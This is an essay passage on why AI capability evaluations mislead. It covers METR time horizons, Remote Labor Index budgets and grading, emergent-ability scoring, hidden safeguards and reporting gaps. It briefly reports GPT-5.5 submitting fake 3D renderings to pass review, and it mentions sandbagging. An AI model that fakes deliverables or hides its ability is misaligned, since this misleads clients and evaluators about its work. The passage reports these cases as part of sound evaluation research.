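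Adaptive task elicitation, another method from 2025, writes new questions based on a model's earlier answers to find systematic failures. It uncovered hundreds of tasks on which leading models failed, in areas from forecasting to online harassment. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, tended to accept a fabrication that was repeated often enough in its context. The method helps show the limits of a model's abilities, but a failure it finds may still come from a bad prompt, and an evaluator who is collecting failures has little reason to try a better one.

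### Tasks that measure something else

A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the capability it is said to measure. Weak construct validity is a widespread problem. *Frontier Lag* describes a 2025 review in which Bean and colleagues examined 445 language-model benchmarks and recommended eight improvements.

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks and records how long human experts take to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is how long experts take on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and nearly all have clear instructions and a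 result that a program can check. Models did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

METR measures a task's length by how long human experts take to finish it, but its experts came to each task with little background, as a new contractor would. An employee who already knew the project would probably finish sooner, so a task that counts as eight hours in the test might take much less time in practice.

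The time a task takes humans isn't a consistent measure of its difficulty for a model, either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

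Outside software, how long a task takes a person may not predict at all how hard it is for AI. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio production, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. People compare each result with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese account of the index's July update, reports that human time did not track difficulty for AI on these projects. We therefore can't infer much from METR's time limits for programming about how long an animation job a model could manage.

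Grading can go wrong, as can the choice of tasks. When CAIS tested whether AI judges could replace the human ones, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by about two and a half, though they still ranked the systems in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model itself. Automated capability discovery also relies on a model's judgement, so it would probably misjudge work like this too. Graders can also reject correct answers because they are in the wrong format, as Du and colleagues' mathematics grader did.

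### Budgets that run out

If a task takes two million tokens and the evaluator allows one million, the model will fail every time, and repeating the test will only make the failure look more certain. METR limits both tokens and time, and checks afterwards whether each model had enough tokens.

The July 2026 update of the Remote Labor Index shows how hard it can be to separate a model's ability from the effect of its budget. When CAIS launched the index in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. In the update, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. But the software around the models had changed too. It now included a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction until it passed or the money ran out. CAIS credits this loop with turning extra spending into better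 work.

Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models, because its tokens cost more. At three times the price, the larger budget would buy about as many tokens as the others could use, but at only twice the price it would buy 50% more. The comparison also left out 22 of the 240 projects for Fable 5, because US export controls interrupted the test. That matters less, since Fable 5 would still have led with 14.6% if it had failed all 22.

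A spending limit on a test can change what the same model is able to do. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so a $150 limit allows at most 3.75 million, and fewer once input is charged. The optional fast mode costs twice as much, so using it under the same limit would halve the number of tokens available to the model.

Testers can check whether a budget is too small by running one model at several budgets. If the score is still rising between $100 and $200, the budget is limiting the score. If it stopped rising at $50, more money probably won't help with that scaffold, although it might with another.

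A limited budget can even make the more capable of two systems score worse. Liu separates what a system could do with unlimited resources from what it can do within a fixed budget, and gives an example in which the task is to say whether two random bits are the same. An old system has access to only one of the bits and always answers "same", so it is right half the time. A new system has access to both bits and could be right every time with unlimited resources, but the only rule it can run within the budget gives the opposite of the correct answer, so it is always wrong.

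An ordinary test could easily miss a capability by limiting how many tokens a model can use. Suppose a new model solves hard problems by reasoning for 5,000 tokens, while an older one answers in 200. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the new model may never reach an answer, and the evaluator could conclude that it is worse.

### Scores near the ceiling

A test that is too easy also fails to show a capability. If two models solve every problem, one may still be far more capable than the other. The hard tier of FrontierMath has nearly reached this point, with a best score of 97.6%.

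On a measure like METR's, a ceiling produces huge uncertainty instead of a full score. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the time a task takes a human, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is 50%. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model solves 80% of them. The evaluator now has to extend the curve beyond the tasks to find where it crosses 50%. If $\beta = 1$, that happens at about 42 hours. If $\beta = 0.5$, it happens at about 109 hours. Yet on four-hour tasks, the two curves predict success rates of 97% and 92%, which a few dozen tasks can't reliably tell apart.

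METR ran into this problem in 2026, even after expanding its collection in January from 170 tasks to 228. The expansion raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the leading horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too conservative.

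As more models approached the ceiling, small choices in the analysis mattered more. METR (2026) found that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's November update added harder tasks, which increased the longest time horizon the test could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. A test that was reliable only up to 16 hours couldn't have established the 27-hour figure for the same models.

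Harder tasks take more expert time to calibrate. If three experts each attempt 40 tasks that take 30 hours, they will spend 3,600 hours, nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Some of their attempts will also fail. METR's earlier analysis mostly averaged the times of people who succeeded and left out those who gave up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting those failures raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore a better guide to how fast models are improving than to exactly how long a task they can do.

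Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so human performance is no longer a useful upper limit for measuring models on those tasks. METR has turned to tasks that require more judgement, which leave plenty of room for higher scores but can't be checked automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

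The failure to design useful evaluations is a reason not to read too much into the 27 hours. But it is harder to interpret than a failed programming task, because a researcher's verdict that an evaluation is useless depends partly on taste and on what the researcher already has. METR could measure how much by mixing in evaluations designed by human experts and seeing how often its staff approve of those.

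### Scores that hide partial progress

A score that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. This problem was central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They collected many tasks, including arithmetic, on which models scored near chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. If abilities really do appear this suddenly, tests on current models are a poor guide to what larger ones will be able to do.

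In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the leaps often come from how researchers score models' answers. The arithmetic is the same as in janus's example of a task with 100 steps. If a model has to write a ten-digit answer and has an independent 90% chance of getting each digit right, the chance that the whole answer is correct is $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$.

| Accuracy per digit | Average number of correct digits | All ten correct |
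|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

If larger models raise the accuracy per digit from 50% to 70% and then to 90%, someone who counts correct digits will see steady progress, but someone who counts only perfect answers will see almost none until the last step. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will usually score zero on it.

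When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how many symbols separated each answer from the correct one, the sharp jump in performance with model size became a gradual rise. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only when the correct option gets the highest probability. They also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

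This is strong evidence that scoring created many of the leaps, but it doesn't show that the leaps were unimportant. Someone who uses a model to calculate a payment needs every digit to be right, so for them the model goes from useless to useful over a short range of sizes. Wei and colleagues had also noticed that a model's loss on these tasks could improve while its score stayed at chance. So the two sides disagreed less about the data than about whether a sudden gain in usefulness should count as a sudden gain in ability.

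Partial credit can also mislead. A model that adds each column of two long numbers but never carries will get about half the digits right, yet it may be no closer to learning to carry than a model that gets fewer right. Accuracy per digit also doesn't determine how many whole answers are correct. For ten-digit answers, 90% accuracy per digit gives about 35% correct answers if the errors are independent, 90% if they are all in one answer out of ten, and none if every answer has exactly one wrong digit. An evaluator who wants early warning should therefore record accuracy both per digit and per answer, and check how the errors are distributed across answers.

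The Remote Labor Index counts a project as complete only if a client would accept the whole of it. If each project had ten independent requirements, a model that met each requirement 69% of the time would complete about 2.5% of projects, which was the best score in October 2025. Meeting each requirement 83% of the time would raise the score to about 16%, which Fable 5 achieved. The record has since risen to 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2 in November and which would require a rate of about 92%. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but this calculation shows how a score could go from negligible to substantial in 13 months without any sudden change in the underlying skills.

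### Different tests, different limits

By autumn 2026, the same model could look nearly perfect or mostly incapable depending on the test. GPT-6 Astra, which holds that 97.6% record in mathematics, completed only about 21% of the Remote Labor Index in Anthropic's comparison. It scored between those two results on a test made of Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 earned an average of 65% of the available points on that test.

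Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at work. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty to separate new models from old ones, not to match what a person can do. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to score well on the benchmarks. Epoch's own tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's staff do.

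Even on Epoch's tasks, a model's apparent limit depends on how success is defined. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models, none of which met the standard that Epoch sets for employees. A model could earn most of the points for a report and still leave an error that made it unfit to publish. Whether a model meets the standard matters most to an employer who is considering replacing a researcher, while its points are more informative for one who is considering giving a researcher an AI assistant.

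Others think the gap between benchmarks and work discredits the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates from METR's data were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

That is a good reason not to use METR's horizons to forecast how much work a company can hand over to AI, but it is weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Naam's estimates connect to METR's scale indirectly, through an index of scores on other benchmarks, and the companies' tasks are messier than METR's. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and a factor of 41 is well within that range.

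If a capability is what a model would reliably do in some set of conditions, success on a clean task shows that the skill exists, while failure on a messy one may come from a missing skill or from something around it, such as a file the model couldn't open. (The Remote Labor Index involves 72 file types.) This matters for safety evaluation because a determined user may tidy up the task first. For example, if a model can do each part of a dangerous project when someone sets it out clearly, its low score on the whole project offers little protection against a person who can divide it up.

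### Safeguards that testers can't see

Test results may also reflect safeguards that a developer has placed around the model. In June 2026, outside testers complained that Claude Fable 5 had undisclosed safeguards, so they could not tell whether the model had failed at a task or a safeguard had interfered. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported on 11 June that the company had changed the policy.

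Suppose a tester sets 100 tasks and the model solves 40. Unknown to the tester, a safeguard made the model fail 30 of the tasks, 20 of which it would otherwise have solved. Without the safeguard, the model would have solved 60. Running the test again won't reveal this. If the tester could see which tasks the safeguard affected, they could report that the model solved 40 of the 70 unaffected tasks and that its ability on the other 30 was unknown.

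Unlike an open refusal, a hidden safeguard produces output that looks like a weak model's honest attempt. This resembles sandbagging, although the model itself may not be holding anything back.

A developer could argue for secrecy because attackers who can see when a request is blocked can keep changing it until it gets through. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the exact rule that triggers a safeguard, but a much weaker one for hiding the safeguard's existence from researchers, who may then publish a false account of what the model can do. People who worry about misuse will then think the model is weaker than it is, and may underestimate what would happen if someone got around the safeguard.

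An organisation approved to use Mythos 5.2 could avoid the problem by giving the same biology tasks to Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which differ only in their safeguards. If Mythos solved 70 tasks and Fable solved 30, the safeguards would account for most of the difference, and the organisation would know that the model can solve more than 30.

### From one model to "AI"

Readers usually hear about a test through a paper or a headline, which may leave out details that would help them interpret a failure. *Frontier Lag* measured how often this happens. It found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models, mostly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

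The audit scores models on a capability index that sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the tested models and the best available ones grew by about four points a year.

The size of that gap is uncertain. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the audit could read stated when the tests took place, so it had to estimate the date for most of them. Among 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model included in the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates for the other papers may be too late, which would make their models seem more outdated than they were. Authors who record the date may also be more careful to use a recent model. Under either explanation, the typical paper tested a model behind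 the frontier, but the gap could be much smaller than the headline figure.

Of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 111 reported whether it was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of such a claim rose by about 23% a year. *Frontier Lag* describes a hypothetical clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search. The study's abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it.

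Several modest handicaps can add up. If each of nine settings lets a model keep 95% of its performance, and the effects are independent, the model keeps 63% overall. At 90% each, it keeps 39%. *Frontier Lag* also works through an example with published programming scores and gets only 12%. That figure deserves little weight, because four of the steps changed the model as well as the setting, and one setting can often make up for another.

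The audit didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, so it can't show how many of the papers' conclusions were wrong. Some of the failures would surely persist in newer models. The audit also relied on a language model to read the papers, and checked a sample against other models because a human panel of that size was too expensive. Still, its main recommendation, that authors state the model, the date and the settings, takes almost no effort to follow and would let a reader judge what a failure means.

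### Reporting a range

Even a paper that lists every setting usually reports a single score, which readers tend to take as the model's limit. Liu proposes to enclose a system's capability between two bounds. The inner bound contains everything evaluators have got the system to do within a stated budget. The outer bound excludes what they have shown it can't do.

For the chemistry model, suppose one prompt solves 80% of calculations and 40% of planning problems, while another solves 50% and 70%. A user who picks one of the two at random each time, with equal odds, will average 65% and 55%. Changing the odds gives other achievable results, all on a line where the two percentages add up to 120. If there is good evidence that no method within the budget could bring the total above 140, the unexplored region lies between 120 and 140. A third prompt that solved 75% and 60% would raise the inner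 bound to 135 and leave much less to find.

The evaluator can use the distance between the bounds to decide when to stop testing. Liu proves that if the bounds are close enough, they also limit how far the system's best performance on an untested task could differ from what the evaluator has already found. The guarantee applies only to tasks built from the same inputs and possible actions, so it doesn't cover an ability that needs a new tool.

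For just ten inputs with two possible actions each, Liu's formula gives about $3.5 \times 10^{22}$ probes as enough to guarantee that the bounds come within 0.1 of each other. An evaluator might need far fewer in practice, but the formula's figure grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a language model can receive more inputs than anyone could list.

A more basic difficulty with the outer bound is that, to set it, the evaluator must know that the system's performance on each probe is close to its best. Nobody knows this about the chemistry model. Without separate evidence about elicitation, an honest range for its test score would be 55 to 100.
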